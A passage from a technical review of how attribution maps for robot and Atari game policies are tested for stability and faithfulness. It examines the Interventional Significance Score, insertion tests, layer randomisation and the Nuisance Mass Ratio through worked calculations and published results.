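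The simplest explanation would be that the methods were tested on different episodes or with different draws of noise. The cosine similarities would then also come from different conditions, making the comparison between methods unreliable. Another possibility is that the policy's random start differed between the clean and noisy runs. Averaging over 200 episodes would not have removed the resulting difference, because a given start has similar effects across tasks, as Lee and colleagues found. There's no direct evidence that this happened.

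*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* describes a better-controlled design, a paired test with matched random starts. The test rescales each component of the arm's action by its typical size in the task and leaves out the gripper. Running all three attribution methods on the same image pairs from this test would give a single action MSE and a fair comparison of the maps.

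The choice of episodes also favours stable results. ISS is built from the policy's own actions, so noise that barely changes those actions will usually barely change the map. This isn't guaranteed, because the episodes were selected using unblurred images, whereas ISS also runs the policy on blurred ones. The other 95% of episodes might give much lower similarities.

The noise strength is also slightly uncertain because the paper uses inconsistent notation for variance and standard deviation. The paper tests only one noise level, so its results can't show whether the maps change gradually or abruptly as noise increases.

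### How high unrelated maps can score

The meaning of 0.995 depends on how much the scores vary within each map. Suppose two maps have the same average score m and the same standard deviation s across cells, but their bright spots have nothing to do with each other. The average product of two matching scores is m², and the average squared score is m² + s². For a large map, the cosine similarity is therefore about

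1 / ( 1 + (s/m)² )

If the scores in each map vary by 7% of their average, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 0.995. The similarity is 0.999 at 3% variation and 0.959 at 21%. The values for all three methods could therefore come from maps that lost their original pattern entirely, though that isn't the most likely explanation. If ISS gives the gripper and the jar far higher scores than everything else, its scores vary by much more than 7%, and 0.995 is a good result. Cosine similarity alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

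For ISS, random masks alone can produce almost exactly this much variation. In the calculation for a policy that every mask affects equally, the chance differences between cells were 6.5% of the average score. Two such maps made with independent sets of masks would have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although neither contains any information about the policy. Using the same masks for the clean and noisy images would remove this source of variation, but the paper doesn't report whether the experiment did so.

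Computing the map several times on the same clean image, before adding any noise, shows how much it varies on its own. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run each method 50 times per input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. To get the distance between two distributions, they divide the area the curves share by the area that either curve covers, then subtract the result from 1. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The top k features count as reliably ranked if every pair among them is further apart than a chosen threshold.

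For normal distributions with the same standard deviation σₑ, whose means differ by Δ, the distance is

d = ( 2Φ(z) − 1 ) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / (2σₑ)

where Φ is the same function as before. In the three-feature example, each ISS score has a standard deviation of about 0.6 after 100 masks. The distance is 0.71 between features 1 and 2, and 0.79 between features 2 and 3. With a threshold of 0.9, neither pair would count as reliably ranked.

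That conclusion is too pessimistic for ISS, because all three scores come from the same masks and tend to rise and fall together. A better estimate comes from comparing the features within each run, where the useless feature 3 ranks above feature 2 only about 1.5% of the time. Conti and colleagues tested their measure on tabular data and found that SHAP rankings were generally more repeatable than LIME rankings. Their measure provides the baseline that the ISS test lacks, although it doesn't involve input noise. If two maps of the same clean image already differ as much as the clean and noisy maps do, the noise has had no detectable effect.

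The top-scoring pixels in Zhang and colleagues' examples also suggest that ISS maps are less stable than 0.995 implies. At one moment of the "close jar" task, 29% of the top-scoring tenth of pixels in the front camera's map lay in nuisance regions when those regions contained Gaussian noise, compared with 56% when an elastic distortion warped the same regions. At least 27% of the top pixels therefore differ between the two maps. This is only one moment from one episode, and elastic distortion is not the same as noise, but it shows how much the pixels a reader would look at first can change.

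### From one noise strength to several

A small calculation shows what a test at several strengths might find. Take the row of pixels with a ball of brightness 0.80 on a background of 0.20, and a policy whose output is simply the sum of all the pixels. Replace one pixel at a time with its value after a Gaussian blur of one pixel's width, and score it by the squared change in the output. With noise on the image and no clipping, the expected score is

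(x − x_blur)² + 0.48σ²

where x and x_blur are the pixel's clean values before and after the blur. The second term appears because the blur smooths away most of the noise, which also changes the pixel.

| Noise σ | Score of the ball | Score of a wall pixel far from the ball | Wall score as a share of the ball's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.131 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.005 | 4% |
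| 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.120 | 48% |

These are averages. In a single noisy image with σ = 0.25, about 4% of wall pixels would score higher than the ball did in the clean image. On a wall of 1,000 pixels, that is nearly 40 bright specks, enough to push the ball out of the ten highest-scoring pixels. Methods that blur larger patches or average over many masks would produce fewer specks.

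The policy hasn't changed, and the noisy map is arguably more accurate. The policy depends on the wall, but blurring a plain wall doesn't reveal this because there is no texture to remove. Noise adds texture, so blurring the wall then reveals the dependence. A map can therefore change under noise because of the probe, even when the policy uses its input in the same way.

Searches of preprints found no experiment that tracks a policy's attribution map across several strengths of Gaussian noise, though one may exist. Three related studies each measure something slightly different.

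*ARB4WM* (2026) compares occlusion maps for four agents that learn a world model, with and without an adversarial attack on the image. The task is to move a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. The attack changes each pixel by at most 0.06 and takes ten steps to find a harmful pattern. The original and attacked images can look identical to a person, yet the maps highlight different regions. The comparison uses a single frame, and changes chosen to do harm are far more powerful than random noise. For a linear policy that weights 10,000 pixels equally, shifting every pixel by 0.06 in the worst direction moves the output 100 times as far as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 typically does. These agents' maps could therefore be quite stable under ordinary camera noise.

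*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the strength of the noise on a task in which the policy swings up a pendulum, but "stability" in the paper refers to the agent's performance. The agent uses attributions during training and performs much worse under noise without them, which suggests that they help it learn. This result doesn't establish that the attributions themselves stay the same under noise.

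*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how well attribution maps pick out the task-relevant pixels in five simulated control tasks with distracting video in the image. The paper's own agent reached an F1 score of 0.57, and two competing agents reached 0.46. The F1 score penalises both missed pixels and false alarms. An advantage of this test is that it compares maps with a known target, but moving video is very different from independent noise at each pixel.

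### A stable map can still be wrong

A program that always highlights the centre of the frame, whatever the policy or image, has a cosine similarity of 1 and a perfect top-pixel overlap at every noise strength. Its RIS is zero as long as all its scores are positive. No attribution method could do better on these measures. The program would also get the best possible result on Conti and colleagues' test for any features with different scores, because the scores never vary between runs.

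Token norm has some of the same weakness. The image encoder computes it before the model combines the image with the instruction, so the map for a given image is the same whether the instruction is "close jar" or "open drawer", and it can't show which object the instruction made relevant. Token norm had the most stable maps in the noise test, but Zhang and colleagues found that, of the three methods, its map changes had the weakest correlation with changes in actions. A map can also be insensitive to part of what the policy has learned. Huber and colleagues found that the blur-based score depended little on the network's output layer.

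An attribution map that changes under noise may still be correct. Suppose a robot normally finds the jar with its front camera, and noise makes that image unusable. If the policy switches to the wrist camera, it may still close the jar with almost the same movements. An accurate map would shift from one camera to the other, and would therefore fail every stability measure based only on the input and the map.

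## Does the attribution depend on the kind of perturbation used?

A stable map can still be wrong, so researchers also test faithfulness, meaning whether the highest-scoring parts of the image are the ones the policy uses. Most of these tests alter pixels and measure how the output changes, as perturbation-based attribution does. The result therefore depends on both the perturbation used to make the map and the one used to test it.

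The choice of perturbation can drastically change how well an attribution map scores. On a Pac-Man agent, a small black occluding patch produced the best-scoring map of any method when the test also used black pixels, but a grey patch produced a map that scored below a random one. When the test used random pixel values instead, the grey patch scored best and the black one scored below random.

### Five methods on four Atari games

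These results come from Huber and colleagues, who believe their benchmark was the first to compare the faithfulness of several attribution methods for game agents. They trained a separate agent for each of Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and computed maps for 1,000 states per game. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents play very well, and the other two play badly.

The benchmark covers occlusion with a solid patch, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar colour and blacks out random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible, and uses each patch's weight as its score.

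All of these methods have settings, such as the size of the patch. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on a sample of ten states and kept the best that took at most about three seconds per map. They judged the settings by the same insertion test that they used for the final comparison, so no method did badly for lack of tuning. (The journal version of their paper corrects the preprint's error in SARFA's formula. The results in both versions are identical, so the error was probably only in the write-up.)

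### Scrambling the network

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. The layer-randomising check, from a 2018 study of image classifiers, tests this by randomising one more layer at a time, starting with the output layer, until the whole network is random. After each step, it computes a new map and compares it with the original.

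Huber and colleagues compared the maps by rank correlation, by the similarity of small windows, and by the direction of edges. Pairs of random maps scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on these measures, so a much higher score means the map has kept some of its original pattern.

Most methods passed this check, but it showed that the blur method depended only weakly on the output layer. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this, while using black circles instead of blur made almost no difference. The problem therefore came mainly from the scoring formula rather than the kind of perturbation.

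A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the weights of the output layer. The original formula gives ½‖WΔh‖². Now replace W with random weights R, which have mean zero and variance s², for an agent with m actions. The expected score is

E[ ½‖RΔh‖² ] = ½ · m · s² · ‖Δh‖²

If blurring one region changes the hidden layer by 3 and blurring another changes it by 1, the first region will score nine times as high on average, whatever the output layer has learned. The map therefore mostly shows where the hidden layer reacts. If the score uses only the chosen action, it equals r·Δh, where r is the row of random weights for that action and Δh is the change in the hidden layer. This score averages zero for both regions, so a random output layer scrambles the map.

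LIME also had a high similarity on the edge measure, though probably for a harmless reason. It divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the network's weights are, so the patch outlines appear in every map.

Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. It shows that the map depends on the weights, but the map could still rank the pixels wrongly.

### Revealing the frame pixel by pixel

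The insertion test checks how well the attribution map ranks pixels by importance. It starts from a canvas that is either all black or filled with random values between 0 and 1. It then restores the original frame's pixels 84 at a time, highest scores first, and runs the agent after each of the 84 steps. If the map has found the important pixels, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against steps.

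Huber and colleagues measured two outputs for the chosen action. The first is its Q-value divided by its Q-value on the complete frame, which partly reflects how good the agent's situation is in general. The second is its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions, so it reflects only how much better the action is than average. The table gives the results for Pac-Man.

| Map | Q-value, black canvas | Q-value, random canvas | Advantage, black canvas | Advantage, random canvas |
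|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patch | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patch | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circle | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME, one of three versions | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

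The two occlusion rows differ only in the colour of the patch, yet their results are nearly reversed. The two maps must therefore rank the pixels very differently for the same agent in the same states. The SARFA rows show a similar reversal for the advantage. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. The 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2, which would give a standard error of about 0.1 for 1,000 independent states. The true error is larger because neighbouring frames of a game are similar, but it is hardly large enough to explain the gaps.

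Frostbite shows the same reversal. The black patch scored 5.65 on the black canvas and 0.56 on the random one, while the grey patch scored 0.50 and 3.54. Breakout is an exception, because the grey patch did no better than the black one on the random canvas and LIME led most of the tests. In eight tests covering both outputs in four games, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues beat random maps every time on a black canvas but only three times on a random canvas.

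The best scores are high enough to cast doubt on the test itself. After division, every Q-value curve ends at exactly 1. If the area is an average over the steps, as the size of the numbers suggests, a score of 3.08 means that the agent valued the half-finished frames about three times as highly as the real one. A map can apparently earn a high score by finding pixels that make the agent greatly overestimate the value of an otherwise black screen, and these need not be the pixels behind its normal behaviour.

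### Why the matching map wins

Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, because it is too similar to how perturbation methods produce their maps. But the insertion test has much the same problem, and this is easy to prove for a linear agent.

Suppose the output is the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the pixels, and occlusion replaces a pixel's brightness with b. Occluding pixel i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − b), which is the pixel's score. Restoring that pixel in an image of uniform brightness b raises the output by the same amount, so the output at any step is the starting value plus the scores of the pixels restored so far. The area under the output curve is largest when the pixels with the highest scores are restored first, so no other map can achieve a larger area than one that uses the same b as the test.

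This also explains why the grey patch did so well on the random canvas. Random values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is mid-grey, so for a linear agent the random canvas is equivalent on average to a grey one.

Suppose an agent's input has three pixels: a ball of brightness 0.8, a paddle of brightness 0.4 and a black background pixel. Their weights are 1, 1 and −2, so the output on the complete frame is 1.2. The last two columns give the average output over the three steps.

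| Map | Ball | Paddle | Background | Black canvas | Grey canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Grey patch | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

Both maps are correct, because the background has no effect as long as it stays black but a large effect if something brightens it. The black patch is better for finding out which objects on the screen matter, since it comes close to deleting them, while the grey patch is better for checking the effect of glare or a lit-up background. Huber and colleagues likewise advise researchers to decide on the question before choosing a method.

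The linear argument doesn't explain the results for blur. SARFA with blur did well on the random canvas and poorly on the black one, which surprised Huber and colleagues because one reason for using blur is to avoid depending on a particular colour. Real agents aren't linear either, so a matching map isn't guaranteed to score best, and in Breakout it often didn't.

### Small noise as the test

XRL-Bench, by Xiong and colleagues, measures faithfulness with small Gaussian noise as well as with masking. Its Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) adds a little noise to the k features with the highest scores and measures the average change in the policy's output f:

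PGI = E | f(x) − f(x′) |

The Prediction Gap on Unimportant features (PGU) does the same for the k lowest-scoring features. A faithful map should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The benchmark computes both for many values of k and uses the area under the curve. AIM and AUM set the important and unimportant features to zero, respectively, and count how often the policy still makes the same decision. A faithful map should have a low AIM and a high AUM.

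Here are the prediction gaps for the two games with images.

| Method | Breakout, PGI | Breakout, PGU | Pong, PGI | Pong, PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1.75 | 0.35 | 2.27 | 0.70 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.76 | 0.38 | 2.45 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.81 | 0.36 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| SARFA | 1.23 | 0.99 | 2.38 | 1.50 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 1.37 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 1.08 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that methods that work backwards through the network are significantly more faithful than perturbation methods. This is clearly true for Breakout, but on Pong both perturbation methods had a higher PGI than DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, and the blur method also had a better PGU than GradientSHAP.

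The test itself also favours gradient-based methods. For a linear policy, the effect of adding noise to a pixel depends on the pixel's weight, not its brightness, so the best ranking for PGI is by the size of the weights, which are the policy's gradient. With zero masking, by contrast, each pixel's effect is wᵢxᵢ, so masking a black pixel has no effect.

The scoring rules also favor methods that can produce negative scores. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features once by score and once by absolute score, and kept the better result. SARFA and the blur method produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and they can't benefit from this choice.

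In Cart Pole, the same attributions can score well with masking and poorly with noise. TabularSHAP, the benchmark's own method, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and explains the trees. It had the best masking scores of seven methods, with an AIM of 0.13 and an AUM of 0.96. But its PGI was 0.45 and its PGU was 0.52, so noise on the features it ranked lowest changed the output more than noise on those it ranked highest. GradientSHAP did worse with masking (AIM 0.27, AUM 0.83) and much better with noise (PGI 0.66, PGU 0.31).

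The switch from zeros to noise may not be the only cause, because AIM and AUM count changed decisions, whereas the prediction gaps measure changes in a numerical output. Trees that imitate the decisions could correctly predict when a decision changes but not how much the output changes.

The perturbation methods' weak results on the four games without images are also hard to interpret. XRL-Bench describes its version of the Greydanus method as a Gaussian blur of the input, even when the input is a list of numbers. In Cart Pole, such a blur would mix the cart's position with its speed. Huber and colleagues point out that image manipulations make no sense for such inputs.

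### Changing the game instead of the picture

The test is circular because it replaces pixels, as does the method that produces the map. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object. They tested maps made in three ways: by computing gradients, by blurring, and by painting whole objects in the background colour.

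They started by surveying 90 papers for claims based on such maps, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims used a map to explain what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further evidence.

One well-known claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps in the wall of bricks through which the ball can reach the top. In one frame, the tunnel had a high attribution score. Atrey and colleagues then moved the bricks sideways without changing the shape of the tunnel. Its score fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. The pattern also didn't hold when they mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle together.

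The claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general is therefore wrong, or at least unsupported, but the map may still have been accurate. An agent that nearly always digs its tunnel in the same place may have learned to use a tunnel only there. Huber and colleagues similarly object that a claim could fail because the map is faulty or because a person misread an accurate one.

The second case comes from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score often ranked as high in attribution as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues repeatedly reset the display to zero, filled it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward under all four manipulations, usually because it died early, and did worst when the numbers were out of order. Yet the display's attribution changed over time almost as it did in the normal game. The correlation between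 the change in reward and the change in attribution was only 0.04 to 0.27.

This result partly supports the maps, since the agent evidently did depend on the display. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the number, or that scrambled numbers would do more harm than frozen ones.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar get higher attribution scores when they are close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest negative correlation between distance and score (−0.28), as the claim predicts. (Another is listed at −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 would fit −0.030 much better, so this is probably a misprint.) When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern in the ordinary frames must have had some cause other than distance.

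The gradient and blur maps gave similar results to the object maps in both Amidar tests, so a better perturbation would not have validated these claims. A map can show that the output depends on certain pixels, but a person has to guess what the agent has learned about them, and only a further experiment can check the guess. The evidence is limited to two games and one training algorithm, though the method would work in any simulator that lets the experimenter move objects.

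### Do ISS maps follow the actions of a robot arm?

For vision-language-action models, the main evidence from 2026 is Zhang and colleagues' test of the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which scores regions by how much blurring them changes the action. In 1,000 random episodes, they altered only the nuisance regions, by changing the texture, distorting the geometry or altering patches. For each episode they measured how much the policy's action and the ISS map changed, then computed the correlation between the two changes.

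| Map | Texture | Geometry | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

ISS's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, given the 1,000 episodes. It is harder to tell whether a high correlation means that the map is faithful.

ISS has a built-in advantage because it uses the policy's actions to compute its scores, while the other two maps come from the image encoder, before the policy has chosen an action. The patch test may favour ISS further, since altering patches closely resembles the masking ISS uses to probe the policy. If the test reuses that masking, it has the same circularity as the Atari benchmark. The resemblance can't have helped ISS much, though, because its lead over attention is almost as large for texture (0.14) and geometry (0.15) as for patches (0.16).

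Part of the correlation for all three maps could also come from differences in the size of the altered area, since nuisance regions fill more of the image in some episodes than in others. Altering a larger area will tend to change both the action and the map more, even if the map is wrong about which regions matter. Zhang and colleagues could check this by comparing only episodes with a similar amount of altered area.

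The test's most serious limitation is that it doesn't check the location of the scores. A program that wrote the eight numbers of the robot's action into eight corner cells of an otherwise blank map would probably get a very high correlation, because the map would change whenever the action did. Yet the map would contain no information about which parts of the image the policy used. An insertion test on the robot's camera images would check the location, and repeating it with several kinds of canvas could also show how much the result depends on the match with blur.

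### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

Zhang and colleagues also use ISS to judge policies. Their Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the top-scoring parts of the image that lie in nuisance regions. If H is the set of top-scoring image tokens and N is the set of tokens in nuisance regions, it is

NMR = |H ∩ N| / |H|

averaged over the inputs. H contains the highest-scoring tokens that together make up k% of the total score. For a good policy, Zhang and colleagues expect a value close to zero, because the robot, the objects and their supports should contain everything it needs.

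The value depends on the camera and on what is in the background. In the "close jar" example, the front camera's value reached 56%, while the wrist camera's stayed between 2% and 15%, depending on how the experimenters altered the nuisance regions.

The size of the nuisance regions also matters, because a completely uninformative map would have an NMR equal to the share of the image they occupy. An NMR of 40% is therefore bad if the background fills 20% of the image, but fairly good if it fills 80%.

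The definition also makes NMR sensitive to the floor in ISS, which is the score that every cell gets from the blurring of other cells. Suppose a map has 49 cells, of which two affect the action and score 10 each, while the rest score 0. Ten percent of the total score is 2, so H contains a single cell and NMR is zero. If every cell also gets a floor of 10, the total becomes 510, and reaching 10% of it takes four cells, two of which have no effect. If those two cells show the wall, NMR rises to 50%, although the policy and the order of the scores have not changed. This problem disappears if the code takes the top tenth of the cells, which is another possible reading of the paper's label "Top-10%".

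The main result is a correlation of −0.77 between NMR and task success. π0.5 attempted 41 tasks in simulation, with 25 trials for each of five random seeds, and each task-seed pair is one data point. The policy succeeded less often on tasks where it relied more on nuisance regions.

Zhang and colleagues tried five cutoffs, with k from 1 to 20, and highlighted k = 10 because it gave the strongest correlation. Picking the best of five exaggerates the correlation, though probably only slightly, because the sets of top-scoring tokens overlap heavily.

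The number of data points is more misleading, because the five seeds of each task share the same objects and instruction and much the same background, so they aren't independent observations. If all 205 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.82 to −0.71. With 41 independent tasks, it runs from −0.87 to −0.61, so the relationship is still strong but its size is much less certain.

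The mix of familiar and new tasks could explain much of the correlation. The policy had trained on 18 of the 41 tasks, and the other 23 were new. If it has both a lower NMR and a higher success rate on familiar tasks, combining the two groups will produce a negative correlation even if NMR and success are unrelated within each group. In that case, a gap between the groups of twice the spread within them, on both measures, gives a correlation of −0.50, and a gap of 3.7 times the spread gives −0.77. Separate correlations for familiar and new tasks would show whether NMR also predicts success within each group.

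An older study of robot arms shows that a policy can attend to the background without failing. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, trained separate policies to reach a target, insert a peg and open a door, and traced the motor commands back through the network to the image. Irrelevant points in the image received more of the attribution as the tasks became harder, and in the door-opening task they scored higher than relevant points, but the robot still completed every task.

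Kim and Choi judged relevance by eye, and their method uses the network's internal weights and activations instead of altering the image. In the door task, the image received only about 30% of the attribution and the joint positions received most of the rest, so the irrelevant points may have had little influence on the movement. But the finding is compatible with the correlation for π0.5. Kim and Choi trained each policy in a handful of fixed set-ups, where a corner of the desk is as good a landmark as the door handle. Relying on such a landmark hurts performance when the scene changes, as it did in the 23 tasks that were new to π0.5.

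## Do the interventions used for explanation disturb correct actions?

Blurring a jar in an image to test whether a robot still reaches for it affects the robot's behavior only if the robot acts on the blurred image. An experimenter can run the policy on an altered copy of the image and discard the resulting action, or let the robot carry it out. A third option is to hide a piece of information for a whole episode and measure whether the policy still earns the same reward, even if it takes different actions.

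### Probing a copy of the input

Most of the attribution methods described so far, including the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), use copies of recorded images, and no robot carries out the resulting actions. Running the policy on copies would be just as harmless on a working robot, as long as the program keeps these probes separate from the real run. If the agent has a memory, the program must restore it after every probe, or the blurred frames will affect later moves. A flow-matching policy also needs separate random numbers for the probes, because otherwise computing an attribution map would change how the robot acts.

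The discarded actions are harder to interpret. If a probe never changes the action, every region scores zero. If it is strong enough to change the action, the image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the action may then change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the policy relies on the hidden region. Atrey and colleagues raised this objection to blurred Atari frames, but it applies to any method that alters pixels.

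Suppose, for example, that two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, with both 0 or both 1 equally likely. Three linear policies output x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂, so they choose the same action on every training image. We take an image with both pixels at 1, hide one of them, and average the action over its possible replacement values. The replacement can either be independent of the visible pixel or match it.

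| Policy | Change from hiding x₁, independent value | Change from hiding x₂, independent value | Change from hiding either, matching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

Independent values for the two pixels create combinations such as 0 and 1, which never occurred in training. The third policy then gets much higher scores than the others, although all three behave identically in normal operation. Its weights are in fact 5 and −4, but training did not favor them over any other pair that adds up to 1. Matching values keep the image similar to those seen in training, but the hidden pixel can then be inferred from the visible one, so every score is zero.

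### Ways to make the altered input less strange

One option is to replace tokens with less disruptive values. The formal definition of ISS replaces an image token with the average token from the training data, which Zhang and colleagues say avoids the artifacts of replacing it with zeros. But an average may not resemble any real example. If a pixel is black in half the images and white in the rest, its average is grey, even though it is never grey in any image. The problem is worse when a token contains many numbers. If a token consists of 1,000 independent numbers with equal spread, its distance from the average token is typically about 32 times the standard deviation of a single number.

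The ISS algorithm uses blur, which preserves local colour and avoids sharp edges. Blur can still disturb a policy's actions, as π0.5's large drop in performance under blur in the *StableVLA* tests showed. It also leaves the colour and rough position of a large object visible, so a low score may only mean that the policy didn't need the fine detail.

Another answer is to replace the removed features with plausible values. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) distinguish "off-manifold" replacements, which ignore correlations between features (the independent values in the example), from "on-manifold" replacements, which preserve them (the matching values). They note that SHAP, a popular software package for attribution, offers only off-manifold approximations, so earlier studies that applied it to policies implicitly assumed independent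 features.

On-manifold replacement has two drawbacks. For camera images, it needs a generative model that can fill in the hidden pixels realistically, and any errors in that model affect the scores. On-manifold replacement also assigns importance to features that the policy doesn't use. In the example, hiding both pixels changes the average action from 1 to 0.5 for all three policies. Sharing that change equally gives each pixel 0.25, even x₂ in the policy that outputs x₁.

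Training can also make masked inputs familiar to the policy. Beechey and colleagues recount that the original approach was to retrain the model for every possible subset of features. The 49 cells of an ISS grid would require about 563 trillion models. Training a single policy on randomly masked images takes far less computation, but the resulting map explains the new policy, not the original one. Such training also teaches the policy to act on whatever remains visible, so it may depend less on each region than the original did. This method suits a developer who plans to use the new policy, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing one.

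Another check is a control experiment that makes an equally strange change to something unimportant, which should do no harm. *VLA-Trace* tried this inside π0.5 by preventing the part that generates actions from reading certain tokens. Blocking the image tokens cut average success on LIBERO from 96.9% to 1.0%, while blocking the instruction tokens only cut it to 95.6%. The paper concludes that the collapse is specific to the image pathway, but the comparison is uneven because an image has hundreds of tokens and an instruction has only a few.

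In the same experiment, however, blocking only two tokens, a line break and a marker that opens the text, lowered success on LIBERO-Long from 93.5% to 57.5%, though it did no harm on the other three suites. Each rate comes from 200 episodes, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. The two tokens mean nothing by themselves, but they may have absorbed information about the instruction earlier in the network, or the network may simply malfunction without them.

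### How ISS chose its settings

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to disturb the policy as little as possible. They tried four values of N, the number of masks, and five values of p, the probability of keeping a cell. For each of the 20 combinations, they sampled 500 episodes and measured the action MSE caused by masking. The table gives the averages over seen and unseen tasks, in thousandths.

| N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
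|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.9 | **3.7** | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

The chosen settings, N = 100 and p = 0.3, had the lowest average MSE, 0.0037. The MSE was 0.0010 on seen tasks and 0.0064 on unseen ones, so masking changed the actions much more when the task was new to the policy.

The number of masks shouldn't affect this result, because the MSE is the average squared change across masks. More masks make that average more precise but don't change its expected value. Yet the row averages in the table range from 4.1 to 5.8, wider than the column averages, which range from about 4.7 to 5.5. The preference for p = 0.3 isn't stable either, since it gave the lowest MSE of the five values with 100 masks but the highest with 50.

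Each combination may have been tested on a different sample of episodes, some harder than others, which could explain the differences between rows. The reported spreads are too small to account for those differences, but they would not reflect this effect if all five random seeds for a combination used the same episodes. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about which setting disturbs the policy least. The choice of N should depend on precision and computing time instead. Doubling the number of masks cuts the random error in the scores by only about 30%.

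A more basic problem is that the least disturbing probe isn't necessarily the most informative. A blur of zero width would give an MSE of zero and a blank map. The linear policy with three features, whose effects on the action are 2, 1 and 0, shows the same problem at less extreme settings. The last column below gives the chance that the useless third feature outranks the second after 100 masks.

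| Chance of blurring each feature | Average squared change in the action | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | about 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | about 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 5.46 | about 1.5% |

The gentlest setting gives the least reliable ranking because it blurs each feature in only about ten masks. For a neural network, heavy masking would make the input more unusual, so the best setting probably lies between the gentlest and the heaviest. Finding it would require measuring the quality of the maps, for example by checking how similar they remain with new masks or by using an insertion test, as Huber and colleagues did.

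The MSE measures the distance from the policy's own clean action, which may itself be wrong, since π0.5 succeeded in only 59% of trials on seen tasks and 24% on unseen ones. A low MSE therefore doesn't show that correct actions stayed correct. Different kinds of change can also produce the same MSE. If the actions aren't rescaled, an MSE of 0.0037 could mean that all eight numbers in the action move by about 0.06 every time, or that the gripper command flips in 3% of the runs and nothing else changes.

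### Comparing with the demonstrated action

*ActGaze* uses the demonstrator's action as its reference, so its score does depend on whether the perturbed action gets better or worse. For a region S, the score is

r(S) = L(image with S altered) − L(clean image)

where L is the policy's training loss on the demonstrated action. In π0.5, this is a squared error in the direction in which the network moves its random starting numbers towards an action. The two losses use the same demonstrated action, robot state, instruction and random numbers, so only the image differs.

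Suppose the demonstrator's action is 0, but a shadow on the table shifts the policy's clean action to 0.30. Blurring the shadow moves the action to 0.05. The squared change is 0.0625, which under ISS would be evidence that the shadow matters. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0025, so r is −0.0875, which means the blur helped. If the blur had instead moved the action to 0.55, the squared change would again be 0.0625, but r would be +0.2125.

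The paper also proves that the two measures agree for an ideal policy. Let Y be the target, Ŷ the best possible prediction from the full image, and Ŷ₋ the best possible prediction without region S. The error without the region is

Y − Ŷ₋ = (Y − Ŷ) + (Ŷ − Ŷ₋)

After squaring and averaging, the cross term disappears, because the errors of the best possible prediction average to zero for any given image. This leaves

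E‖Y − Ŷ₋‖² − E‖Y − Ŷ‖² = E‖Ŷ − Ŷ₋‖²

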